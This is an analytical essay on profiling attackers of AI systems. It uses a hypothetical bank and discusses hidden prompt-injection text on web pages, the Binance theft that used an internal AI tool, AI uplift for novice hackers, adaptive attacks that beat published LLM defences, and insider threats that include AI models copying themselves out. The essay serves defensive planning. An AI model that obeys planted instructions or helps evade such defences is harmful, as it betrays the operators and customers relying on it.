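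Which of the two attacks was cheaper depends on what the attacker pays for queries and for skilled labour. At the bank, with five selfies per application, the winners' 320 queries would take 64 applications and the other attack's 608 would take 122. The bank assumes that an application costs the ring between €50 and €150, so the applications would cost €3,200 to €9,600 for the winners' attack and €6,100 to €18,300 for the other. A ring might still prefer the 608-query attack if saving those queries meant paying skilled people for several extra weeks. Submission dates are only a rough guide to hours worked, since a team may have started late.

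Researchers seldom measure what an attack costs the attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 1,549 papers accepted by the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and those counted only expenses. None measured the attackers' labour. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore recommend including cost in threat models. They also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

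Facebook's spam detection shows why counting queries can mislead. It has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The outer layers stop attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. Deep learning is used mostly in the last layer, which few messages reach. The outcome reflects several layers and arrives with a delay, so a spammer learns little from it about any one model.

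The slides for "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" end with "We cannot prove it (yet)". Three years later, elShehaby and Matrawy cited the paper in saying there was no concrete evidence that anyone had used gradients to evade an intrusion detector in practice.

Nasr and colleagues, who attacked Gmail's file sorter, give a reason not to be too reassured by this. An attacker without gradients can change a file at random, keep whichever change helps most, and repeat. They assume, without having tested it, that such an attack would otherwise proceed much like theirs, and that gradients mainly help find the promising changes sooner. The assumption is reasonable where attackers can make unlimited attempts on their own copy of a model, as they could with Gmail's, but it doesn't apply to an opportunist with five selfies. The ring with a copy of the bank's model could make unlimited attempts,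 so the bank should still fix a weakness that its testers found with gradients.

### Instructions on web pages

Prompt injection is better documented. Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts for text meant to instruct a language model. They confirmed about 15,300 instances on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, such as code comments, and many of the others used formatting that hides them from human readers. A few reused templates accounted for most of the instances.

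The people who can place such text include site owners, people who contribute content to the sites, and outside attackers. Khodayari and Acharya describe the practice as a growing source of tension between automated systems and the sites they draw on, which suggests that some owners are defending their own pages. A site owner who plants an instruction to disrupt visiting models is an unusual adversary of whoever runs those models. The owner has probably never heard of the bank, controls one site, and won't try another method if the bank's agent ignores the text. The heavy reuse of templates suggests that many of the people who plant instructions copied them and have little skill.

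If the bank's customer-service agent opened 1,000 web pages a day and met these pages as often as the search did, it would come across three or four a year. That is a fair first estimate of the danger from attackers who aren't targeting the bank. It doesn't cover a fraudster who writes to the agent directly, because that person chooses what the agent reads. The study also counted planted instructions, any of which may fail.

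### Tampered software and the Binance theft

In May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast that attackers would almost certainly exploit AI systems that companies had connected to their data and operations. According to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*, the agency expected them to use prompt injection, software flaws and attacks through suppliers.

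The largest known case since then is the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) and The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) summarise the company's initial report, and Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* adds some details. The attackers worked in four steps:

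- In June, an engineer who worked on the wallet systems used a search engine to look for a popular AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software. Binance's security team noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials. By then the attackers had learned the engineer's role and who the engineer's colleagues were.
- In September, they approached another employee on a legitimate job-hunting platform, posed as executives, and set a coding assignment that contained malicious code. The security software did not detect the infection.
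- On 20 October, working from that employee's computer, they used one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two more engineers. One of these had permission to deploy software on the company's infrastructure.
- On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to deploy a program of their own, reached the service that signs transactions, and emptied wallets. In one four-minute stretch they moved 233 million units of the currency XRP.

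The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean state-sponsored hacking unit, and said it had observed members converting the stolen assets into another currency. The sister of North Korea's leader called the accusation a "grave political provocation". Binance's own findings are preliminary.

The Block's account does not specify how the attackers used the AI tool. They may have tricked it, or given it orders from a computer on which an authorised employee had logged in. In the second case, the tool did what its designers intended, and a test of its resistance to prompt injection would have found no fault. Limiting what the tool could do on other people's computers would have helped in both cases. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers the use of the victim's own AI tool to be what was new about the attack. According to UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal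 AI was used in hack*, Segal said the other steps, including the fake recruiter and the overly broad permissions, did not require a language model.

The bank should therefore list an outsider who controls an employee's computer among the plausible attackers of the lending department's closed tool. The consequences of such an attack would grow with every system the bank connected to the tool.

The state unit behind this theft took money, whereas Banerjee and Aarne expect states to seek military or political advantage. A company with only cash to steal would have left states off its list of adversaries if it had inferred their aim from the label "state". The attackers prepared for at least four months, which falls in the second-longest of Zhang's five time tiers. Although the company stopped the June infection, the attackers learned from it whom to approach next.

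Very different kinds of attackers use tampered components. The lone researcher whose text ended up in DeepSeek's training data and the group that tampered with Homebrew both relied on developers who took material from the internet without checking it. The bank can't infer the type of attacker from a tampered component, and shouldn't assume that an attacker who uses an easy method has few others.

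### People who misuse commercial models

Companies that run AI models can observe some of the people who try to misuse them. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) used MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue to classify a year of cases they had investigated at the AI company Anthropic. The cases covered 832 accounts, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*. About two-thirds of the accounts used the company's models to write malware, and 6.5% used them to help move between computers inside a network the attackers had already entered. One state-sponsored group connected Anthropic's coding agent to other software and turned it into a platform that carried out attacks by itself.

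Guru and colleagues question whether an attacker's technical sophistication, or the number of techniques the attacker uses, is a good measure of how dangerous that attacker is. If a model can supply techniques on request, a long list of them may reflect the model's ability more than the attacker's. This is a problem for schemes that rely on skill, such as Cyber Prep and the Generic Threat Matrix, and for assessors who infer an attacker's ability from an attack.

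The 832 accounts are not a fair sample of attackers. Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models, and a careful group may choose a model it can run privately. An account is also not necessarily one person, because illegal resellers sell access to commercial models.

### What AI tools do for a beginner

Zhang's profiles, like RAND's levels, treat skill as something an adversary has or hires. AI tools make skill easier to acquire, and two RAND experiments within a year of each other produced very different estimates of how much easier.

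*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), which the UK AI Security Institute commissioned, reports a randomised trial run between September 2025 and January 2026. It had 157 participants, some of them novices and others with technical backgrounds. Half could use leading chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half could not. Participants worked on three chains of challenges, each covering all the stages of an attack.

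Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. The differences in completion and speed were generally not statistically significant. With fewer than 80 people on each side, and fewer still in each skill group, a gap of 18 points could arise by chance.

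The novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave people some basic skills or the motivation to carry on. Safeguards slowed the participants down. Half of those with AI got at least one refusal, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-ups.

Four weeks after RAND published these results on 28 May 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they had given the same challenges to Claude Code, a coding agent, using models current in April. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person intervened only when a process got stuck. The participants in the trial had eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. From the RAND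 results alone, a bank could reasonably have concluded that beginners would remain beginners for some time.

The retest used newer models and also let them act on their own, so it can't show how much each change contributed. It also did not involve novices. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install the agent could do the same, but they acknowledge that some people would find the installation daunting. The target systems had no defenders who could notice an attack and respond, and the researchers say future evaluations need to include defenders.

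Even with these reservations, the attack now falls in the lowest of Zhang's tiers for money, time and knowledge of the field. One model also saved time and money by using a different model's earlier progress on the same system. Outside a test, an incompetent attacker might get in through a hole that a competent one left open, and investigators would have trouble telling them apart.

Skilled attackers may gain as much from AI as less skilled ones, or more. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a three-day contest run by Hack The Box, a company that offers hacking exercises, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. The teams with agents completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as those without. Among elite teams the ratio was as high as 4.1, while less skilled teams did worse. The company ran the study itself, and the teams that used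 agents may have differed from the rest in other ways.

The contest and the trial measured different things. Finishing one easy attack is an achievement for a novice, while an expert benefits from finishing many. The bank should therefore expect more people to be capable of a simple break-in, and more attacks from each ring that already has specialists.

### More attacks, faster and cheaper

On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", sets of AI agents that security professionals had built to test their clients' defences. They combined these with cheap open models or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. The most prominent framework was Artex, which the FBI says both criminals and state-sponsored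 groups use.

The NCSC found that the weaknesses attackers exploited were not new. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that most were easy targets, such as default or leaked passwords, badly configured infrastructure, and poorly protected interfaces between programs. ARTEX-like tools search faster and more exhaustively than people working without them, learn from failures immediately, and cost little to run. The agency thinks organisations could prevent nearly all of these attacks by following established advice.

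These were attacks on organisations in general, and few may have involved an AI system as the target. They matter for profiles because the same attackers could go after the server that holds a bank's model. They also affect the attack budget, because a person may give up after trying 30 ways in, but an agent will try every one it can find. Some of the NCSC's advice directly limits that budget, including caps on requests per account, error messages that don't help the agent plan, and decoy credentials that no honest user would touch, which raise an alarm and use up the agent's attempts.

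Infosecurity Magazine also reports that the security firm Infrawatch found 10,848 services running such frameworks on 8,105 hosts. Legitimate testers use the same software, so this isn't a count of attackers.

### How quickly a profile goes out of date

Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks* reports that UK ministers wrote to businesses in April 2026 to say that the cyber capabilities of leading AI models were doubling about every four months, compared with every eight months before. The figure came from the AI Security Institute. Capabilities grow almost threefold in a year at the older rate and eightfold at the newer one. A bank that reviews its attacker profiles every January would be planning by December for attackers with far weaker tools than those available. However, model capabilities are only an upper limit on what criminals do with them, and criminals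 may take months to catch up.

The parts of a profile do not age at the same speed. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) considers AI unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. A sensible timetable for the bank might be:

| Entry | What AI tools change | When to review it |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Little so far | When the bank offers something new to steal |
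| Skill and knowledge | Attackers can get help with steps they don't understand | Every few months, and after a major model release |
| People and time | One person can keep agents searching day and night | Same |
| Money | Some attacks now cost a few dollars | Same |
| Access | Employees' own AI tools add ways in | Whenever the bank installs such a tool or connects it to another system |

The bank's estimate of a 1% yearly chance that a ring steals its model is worth reviewing. The bank expects to lose €5.7 million in such a theft, so a measure that reliably prevents it for €100,000 a year pays for itself once the chance exceeds about 1.8%. If the bank chose 1% because it assumed that few criminals could break into the server, and the server has a known flaw that nobody has repaired, the retest is a reason to raise the estimate. The retest didn't cover synthetic video, so it is no reason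 to think that opportunists have become better at making it.

Forecasts of attackers' methods need the same care. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* reports that the NCSC's annual report for 2026 predicted attackers would use AI more to extend existing techniques than to find new vulnerabilities. The week before, governments and companies had been rushing to fix two critical flaws, found with the help of AI, in a programming language that 70% of websites depend on. In early December the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which says progress in leading models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

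### What the record leaves out

Investigators can miss a successful attack altogether, as the bank does when a fraudster passes for a customer, or they can know about an attack but miss the part AI played in it. The day after the Binance theft, a security specialist and an industry official told the newspaper The National that they saw no sign that the attackers had used AI (*Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn*, 2026). Four days later, Binance disclosed the role of its internal AI tool. Anyone who had classified the theft from the first accounts would have recorded it as an ordinary break-in.

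The rise the NCSC reported may have the opposite bias. The agency describes the new frameworks as noisy and easy to detect, so attackers who use them carelessly are probably overrepresented among known cases. It warns that later frameworks may be stealthier, in which case detected attacks could fall while total attacks rise.

Many victims do not report the attacks they find. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, while its warning service alerted 8,500 organisations to suspected compromises, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because some suspicions turn out to be wrong, but they suggest that the reports cover only some attacks. Segal notes that an employee who opened a malicious file during a job interview may keep quiet, because reporting it means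 admitting to looking for another job on a work computer. Segal urges companies to promise in advance not to punish people who come forward. The bank's reviewers might likewise hide that a fraudster had fooled them.

Companies also choose what to publish. In May 2026, five months before the theft, Binance announced that its AI security systems had protected its customers from $10.53 billion in potential losses. The Block's *Binance says AI security systems prevented $10.5 billion in user losses* (2026) reports the company's claim that it stopped 22.9 million scam and phishing attempts in the first quarter of 2026, while the OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026) gives the same number for the five quarters from the start of 2025. Outsiders can't check how the company decided what counted as an attempt or a potential loss.

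The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, included a company's advertisement for its defences in a monitor of AI incidents, with a summary written by an AI system. A researcher who counted the monitor's entries to estimate how often people attack AI systems might therefore count the advertisement as an attack. Raff and colleagues reviewed supposedly real attacks, most of them from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, and noted that academics had carried out some of them without malice. Such cases prove that an attack is possible, but don't show who would want to carry it out.

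Binance's report on the theft says the company detected and prevented 57 other attacks in 2026 that it suspects North Korea was behind. By that count, it stopped 57 of 58 attacks, or 98%, in a year when it lost $6.3 billion. The figure is flattering because it covers only the attacks the company noticed and counts every blocked attack as a complete success, although the June infection helped the attackers even after the security team had dealt with it. The bank would learn more from its own blocked attacks if it recorded what each attacker could have found out before being stopped.

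A lack of reports is stronger evidence that an attack is rare when the attack would be easy to notice. If thousands of people were holding silicone masks up to the bank's app, reviewers would have seen some of them, so a lack of reports is decent evidence that few people try it. A ring that practises on a stolen copy of the model leaves no trace at the bank until it applies, and may leave little even then. The bank shouldn't lower its estimate of how likely such a ring is just because nobody has reported one.

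## Which attacker to plan for

The bank knows roughly what each attacker would cost it, but it still has to decide which ones its defences should stop. Security specialists give three answers. A defender can plan for the strongest attacker imaginable, plan for the attackers the system will probably face, or state which attackers the system should withstand and which it is not expected to.

### The strongest attacker

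Cipher designers have planned for the strongest attacker for well over a century. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about how it works except the key. Security specialists call this Kerckhoffs's principle. He reasoned that many people have to know the design, any of them may reveal it, and an army can change a key far more easily than a whole system.

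Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. Secrecy fails. Employees leave, suppliers sell the same model to several customers, and attackers can train a substitute that behaves much like the original.
2. Attackers study a defence and change their methods to defeat it.
3. Tools spread. In RAND's trial, few people completed the harder hacking challenges, and within months a coding agent solved all of them for under $20.
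4. Adversaries appear whom nobody expected.
5. A system that withstands an attacker who knows its design, adapts to it and has ample computing power will also withstand everyone weaker, so the defender should plan for that attacker.

The best recent evidence on adaptation comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 published defences for language models. Some aim to stop users from extracting harmful material, and others to stop planted text from hijacking the model. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, typically after trying a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose attack.

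The researchers instead adjusted their attacks to each defence. They used automated methods and also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants.

| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions (3 tested) | Remind the model of its task or mark the text it should trust | Above 95% against all three |
| Training on attack examples (3) | Teaches the model to ignore or refuse known attacks | 96% to 100% |
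| Separate filters (4) | A second model screens inputs or outputs | Above 90% against three, 71% against the other |
| Hidden checks (2) | Rely on something the attacker does not know | 95% against one; the other did little better than no defence |

Two of the defences that used extra instructions had let through as few as 1% of the attacks from a fixed list. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human contestants together succeeded in all of them.

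The tests favoured the attacker in some respects. The automated attack on the filters had access to each filter's confidence score, which a fraudster emailing the bank's customer-service agent would never see. Nasr and colleagues also allowed a large amount of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. But human contestants with only limited information and feedback still beat every defence they faced. The results are strong evidence that a defence tested only on old attacks may offer very little protection.

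Keeping the defence secret helped a little, but not enough to rely on. Against one of the hidden checks, the attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and 95% when the attacker knew it in full.

The comparison with ciphers is weaker when it comes to the burden on the defender. Adding one bit to a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, with almost no extra work for the owner. None of the 12 defences gives the defender a similar advantage. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy, and a stricter filter blocks more harmless messages. Planning for a very strong attacker is therefore practical in cryptography but may not be for the bank.

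A model's parameters also work poorly as a secret key, because the owner can't easily change them and every answer the model gives reveals a little about them. Google's defence for Gmail follows Kerckhoffs's principle more closely, because it scrambles the input with a separate key that the company could replace if it were stolen.

Even the strongest attacker that defenders plan for has limits that somebody chose. Cryptographers, for example, assume an attacker who can do only a certain amount of computation. In tests of handwriting recognition, the most robust model available failed completely once the attacker could alter the background. A defender who plans for "the strongest attacker" without listing what that attacker can do has probably overlooked some of the attacker's abilities.

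### The likely attackers

The first argument for planning around likely attackers is that protection against the worst case reduces accuracy and costs money every day, whether or not the attack comes. Raff and colleagues modeled the costs and found that for many companies a robust model would cost more than the attacks it prevented.

A defence can be useful without stopping everyone. Apruzzese and colleagues valued defences against attackers with limited knowledge because such attackers are more common. Nasr and colleagues argue for testing against the strongest attacker, but they still recommend filters as a limited part of a defence because filters stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

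The argument also depends on the defender having a limited budget and being able to judge which attackers are likely. The bank's judgement doesn't have to be precise. The existing fraud ring costs it €240,000 a month, or €2.88 million a year. The ring with a stolen copy of the model costs it an expected €57,000 a year if the chance of such a theft is 1%. That chance would have to be about 50% before the two cost the same, so the bank could underestimate it by a factor of ten and still be right to deal with the existing ring first.

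Worst-case protection can also delay ordinary customers. Suppose the customer-service agent receives 2,000 genuine emails a day, and a stricter filter raises the share it wrongly blocks from 1% to 4%. Each day, 60 more customers would wait for an employee to read their message, even if no attacker ever writes.

Planning for likely attackers works poorly when attacks are rare and ruinous, because the defender has little to base a probability on. The bank has counted hundreds of applications from the fraud ring but has never seen a ring with a copy of its model. The average loss doesn't show whether the bank could survive such an attack. Attackers with limited capabilities also become more capable once better tools become cheap.

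### A declared limit

Some defenders avoid choosing between these policies by publishing the limit of what their system can withstand. No system withstands every attacker. Vassilev's proof about guardrails shows this formally for language models, and it is clearly also true of a bank with human employees. People who depend on a system can prepare for attacks beyond its limit only if they know what that limit is.

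A useful declaration describes the attacker's means, the success rate that the defender will tolerate, what lies outside the limit, and how long the claim holds. The bank could write:

*Until June 2027, the identity check should accept no more than 2% of fraudulent applications from a group that spends up to €50,000 over three months. It will not withstand a group that has a copy of the model or help from the bank's staff.*

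The bank couldn't honestly publish this today, because the ring gets 12% of its applications accepted. Writing the sentence would show the bank's managers that they need either a better detector or a more modest claim.

The bank can still defend against an attacker excluded from the declaration. For example, it could limit transfers from new accounts, which would halve its loss from any ring, including one with a bribed reviewer. The managers can see from the declaration that the model won't protect against such an attacker.

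One objection is that criminals can use a published limit to work out where to attack. But the bank can give its supervisor and insurers the full version and publish a shorter one, and a ring that can afford to bribe a reviewer has probably already thought of doing so. The more serious objection is that a company can set its limit wherever its current defences happen to reach. To decide where the limit ought to be, the bank still needs to know which attackers are likely and how bad the worst of them would be.

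### When the profile is wrong

Suppose the bank had recorded the fraud ring's budget as $1,000 instead of $50,000. The replacement model would have looked better in the earlier tests, since it refused 99% of fraudulent applications at that budget and the current model refused 98%. If the bank then switched models, the ring would spend its full $50,000 and get 30% of its applications accepted. It would open 60 accounts a month instead of 24, and the bank would lose €600,000 a month instead of €240,000.

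A bank that planned for the strongest attacker would have avoided this mistake, because it would have looked at the most expensive attacks first. A bank that plans for likely attackers can get much of the same protection by testing at several times the budget it expects an attacker to have. An attacker's budget is one of the least certain entries in a profile, which is already a reason to test above the estimate.

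Declaring a limit on attack cost would have made the cause of the bank's loss easier to find, though it wouldn't have prevented the loss. If the bank had stated that it tested attacks costing up to $1,000, the first good synthetic video would have shown that the limit was too low. If it had stated $50,000 and the same video got through, the fault would have been in the model or the tests. The two errors need different fixes, and without a written limit the managers may argue about which one occurred.

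### An adversary nobody foresaw

The case for planning around the strongest attacker assumes that a defence against strong attackers also stops unknown ones. The bank's list of attackers is a counterexample, because it originally left out relatives and carers, who can ask the document's real owner to look at the phone. Testing with better fakes would not reveal this attack, because the document and the face are both real.

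Planning for likely attackers works no better here, because nobody can estimate the probability of an attacker they haven't thought of. Listing the people who can reach each part of the system identified the relative as a possible attacker.

A declaration can account for unforeseen adversaries better by listing means of attack than by listing types of attacker. If the bank lists "opportunists and fraud rings", a reader can't tell whether it deliberately excluded relatives or forgot them. "Anyone who submits a picture of a face other than the owner's" covers opportunists, rings, and kinds of impostor that nobody has thought of yet, and it shows that a relative who brings the real owner is outside the limit. The declaration should also state that the bank makes no claim about anything it doesn't list.

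### Published weights

Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download, and Zhang stresses that this is irreversible. The developer cannot see or stop people who run the model on their own computers, remove its safeguards through further training, or pass it on. Published models are also capable. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge.

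Planning for likely attackers works badly when a developer releases a model's weights, because the profile would have to stay correct for as long as anyone keeps a copy. A developer might judge in January that the people who want to misuse a model lack the skill, but by June better tools might have made up for that, and the developer could no longer withdraw the model. The developer should therefore plan for the strongest attacker, present or future. In practice, this means assuming that someone will remove the safeguards and asking whether the model would be acceptable without them.

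A declaration still helps people who build on the published model, because they learn what its developer tested. But the developer can't lower the risk later by changing the declaration.

When a published model is the target of the attack, a company can stop using the model even though it can't recall the copies. If the bank's face-comparison model were public, the bank could no longer treat a ring with a copy as a 1% possibility, because any ring could get one for free. But the bank could switch to another model, and the published copy would then be of little use against the bank. If a published model instead helps people attack others, nobody can counter the threat by switching models.

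### Nationality and prejudice

Adversary profiling risks singling people out by race or nationality, as police profiling does. Profiles draw on past cases, which reflect whom investigators chose to look at. If the bank's reviewers check applicants from one country more closely, they will find more fraud among them, and the next profile will seem to justify the extra checks.

Suppose the bank learns that the ring's members come from one country, as do 5% of genuine applicants, and decides to refuse everyone of that nationality. In a month it would refuse 4,940 genuine customers and stop at most 200 applications from the ring, so at least 96% of the refused applications would be genuine. Wrongly refusing a customer costs the bank €100, so the rule would cost €494,000 and save at most €240,000.

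It probably wouldn't save even that. The ring applies with stolen documents, which show the victims' nationality. If the ring noticed the rule, it would buy documents from somewhere else. The bank would have treated thousands of people as suspects because of what others did, which is unjust as well as useless.

A profile should record only what changes an attacker's means or willingness to attack. This includes government backing, which brings money, legal cover and access. The FBI's attribution of the October 2026 theft from Binance to a North Korean state unit is therefore relevant, but it gives no reason to suspect a customer or an engineer with a Korean name.

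Prejudice can still influence the insider profile. A company worried about foreign intelligence services would do better to apply the same checks to everyone who can copy the model's files than to single out its foreign-born staff. Unfair suspicion also makes staff less likely to report their own mistakes. The October 2026 attackers got further into Binance through the computer of an employee who had reason to keep quiet about a job interview.

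### Declared limits in EU law

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes scoring people's creditworthiness but leaves out checks that only confirm that people are who they claim to be. Article 15 would probably apply to the bank's lending model but not to its identity check.

*Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance. It lists kinds of attack, including poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality, and calls for measures that suit the circumstances and the risks. Providers must also declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use.

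Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't describe the "unauthorised third parties" whose attacks high-risk AI systems must withstand. Recital 76, in the law's explanatory preamble, adds only that they are "malicious". Providers can hardly decide which measures suit the risks without some idea of who would attack, so they need an attacker profile, but the article doesn't require them to write one. Its wording also fits insiders poorly, because a bribed reviewer is authorised and may not count as a third party.

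Article 15 doesn't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. It didn't change Article 15's wording, but it added that a high-risk system that meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, will count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

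The standard that will give Article 15 its detail is still a draft. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), from the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, treats identifying vulnerabilities and identifying threats as separate tasks and requires providers to document both. Its part on adversarial testing has a heading for assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, but none for the attacker's money, time or motive. The text may change, as the draft was open for public comment until 15 July 2026, according to its entry from the German standards body (DIN, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026).

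The EU has gone further with the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories as of December 2025. The code's part on safety and security concerns only a few companies (its drafters assumed between 5 and 15).

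Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each signatory has to define a "Security Goal" that names the threat actors its security measures should stop. These must include at least two kinds:

- Non-state external threats. The glossary describes operations comparable to the work of about ten experienced professionals, who spend several months and up to €1 million, have major attack infrastructure, and start without access to the company. This closely matches the third of RAND's five levels of operational capacity.
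- Insider threats. These include disgruntled employees, industrial spies, and AI models that try to copy themselves out. The definition also covers accidental leaks, so it includes some people who aren't adversaries at all.

Signatories may not plan for less than the ten professionals, and they must add any other threat actors they expect. This minimum addresses much of the objection that companies will set a conveniently low limit. But the company still makes the hardest decision, because it has to plan for a state's hackers only if it expects them.

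The chapter exempts a model from these security rules if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights are already public. This makes sense because few people would spend €1 million to steal a model worse than one they can download for free. When signatories measure what a model can do, the chapter also requires their testers to be at least as good at drawing out its abilities as the people they fear will misuse it.

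### Twelve developers' policies

AI developers also describe attackers in their safety policies, which set out how they will test and control their most advanced models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these policies differ in how they define levels of risk and how often they require tests. Zhang collected every description of a threat actor related to cyberattacks or to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the policies of the twelve developers that had published one by 21 April 2026.

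| Developer | Description of the attacker | What a tester could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Magic | For cyberattacks, someone with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing | Recruit such a person and set those limits |
| Amazon | For cyberattacks, someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of them | Recruit, but guess the time and money |
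| Microsoft | For weapons, people with a PhD or a science education; for cyberattacks, a "low-skilled actor" | Recruit for weapons, guess for cyberattacks |
| Google DeepMind | For weapons, "low to medium resourced actors" | Guess what counts as medium |
| G42 | "Even a determined actor" | Very little |
| Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia | None | Nothing |

A company can describe attackers precisely for one danger and vaguely or not at all for another. Anthropic's policy describes people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, when it discusses weapons, but it doesn't describe a cyberattacker. OpenAI's policy defines a novice for biological and chemical weapons, but elsewhere only mentions "terrorists" and "professional hackers".

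Several of the companies that use vague labels also promise realistic tests. Meta, for example, wants to imitate competent adversaries and take into account what they can spend. Zhang objects that a test can be realistic only for a particular attacker, so readers can't check the promise unless the policy describes that attacker.

Google DeepMind argues in its policy that the people a model would help most with weapons have few resources, so they are unlikely to steal the model with the skill of RAND's third level. This would justify lighter protection for the weights only if nobody more capable steals them and passes them on. One attacker may steal a model and another misuse it, so a developer needs a profile of each.

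The policies in the survey date from July 2024 to April 2026, and developers revise them often, so some of the wording may have changed. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, are mostly missing because they have not published descriptions of this kind. This gap matters most because they can't correct a mistake after release.

### Can anyone check a declared limit?

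Outsiders can easily check whether a declaration exists and whether it is specific. A test could show that Magic's declaration is wrong, but no test could show that a system fails to stop "a determined actor", because whoever gets through might have been unusually determined.

It is hard to confirm that a system withstands the declared attacker. A successful attack within the stated limits disproves the claim, but a failed one is only weak evidence for it. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can at most fail to show that a defence is broken.

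Showing by testing that a skilled team is unlikely to steal a model can be expensive. Suppose a company hires a team that matches the Code's ten professionals, and the team fails. If every such team has the same chance of success, this shows, at 95% confidence, only that the chance is no higher than 95%. Ten failures in a row would lower that limit to 26%. To show that the chance is below 5%, the company would need 59 failures in a row, which could cost €59 million at up to €1 million each. For an attacker like the bank's fraud ring, which makes hundreds of attempts, testers can get a useful figure much more cheaply. They can't imitate RAND's highest level, which involves 1,000 people and up to $1 billion.

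Reviewers can't rely only on the outcome of attacks. They also have to check things like whether the company encrypts the model's weights, how many people can copy them, and whether staff notice a simulated break-in. These checks can show that the declared attacker would succeed, but they don't prove that it would fail.

Companies that sign the EU's Code report their Security Goal to the AI Office, the European Commission's body for AI, along with their security measures and an explanation of how these meet the goal. They also have to pass on any available reports from outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. However, the Code asks for regular outside reviews only where a company's own expertise is inadequate, and the company is the first to judge that. Companies have to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they may remove sensitive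 details from it.

An actual theft is the most convincing test, but it can be hard to interpret. Attackers rarely reveal their budget, and a company whose model was stolen has an incentive to describe the thieves as exceptionally sophisticated. Investigators can estimate the effort from the tools and time the attackers used, though a state that reuses an old browser flaw may appear to have far fewer resources than it does. A company could make disputes about an attacker's resources easier to settle by writing down in advance what evidence would place an attacker inside its limit, and by letting someone else judge.
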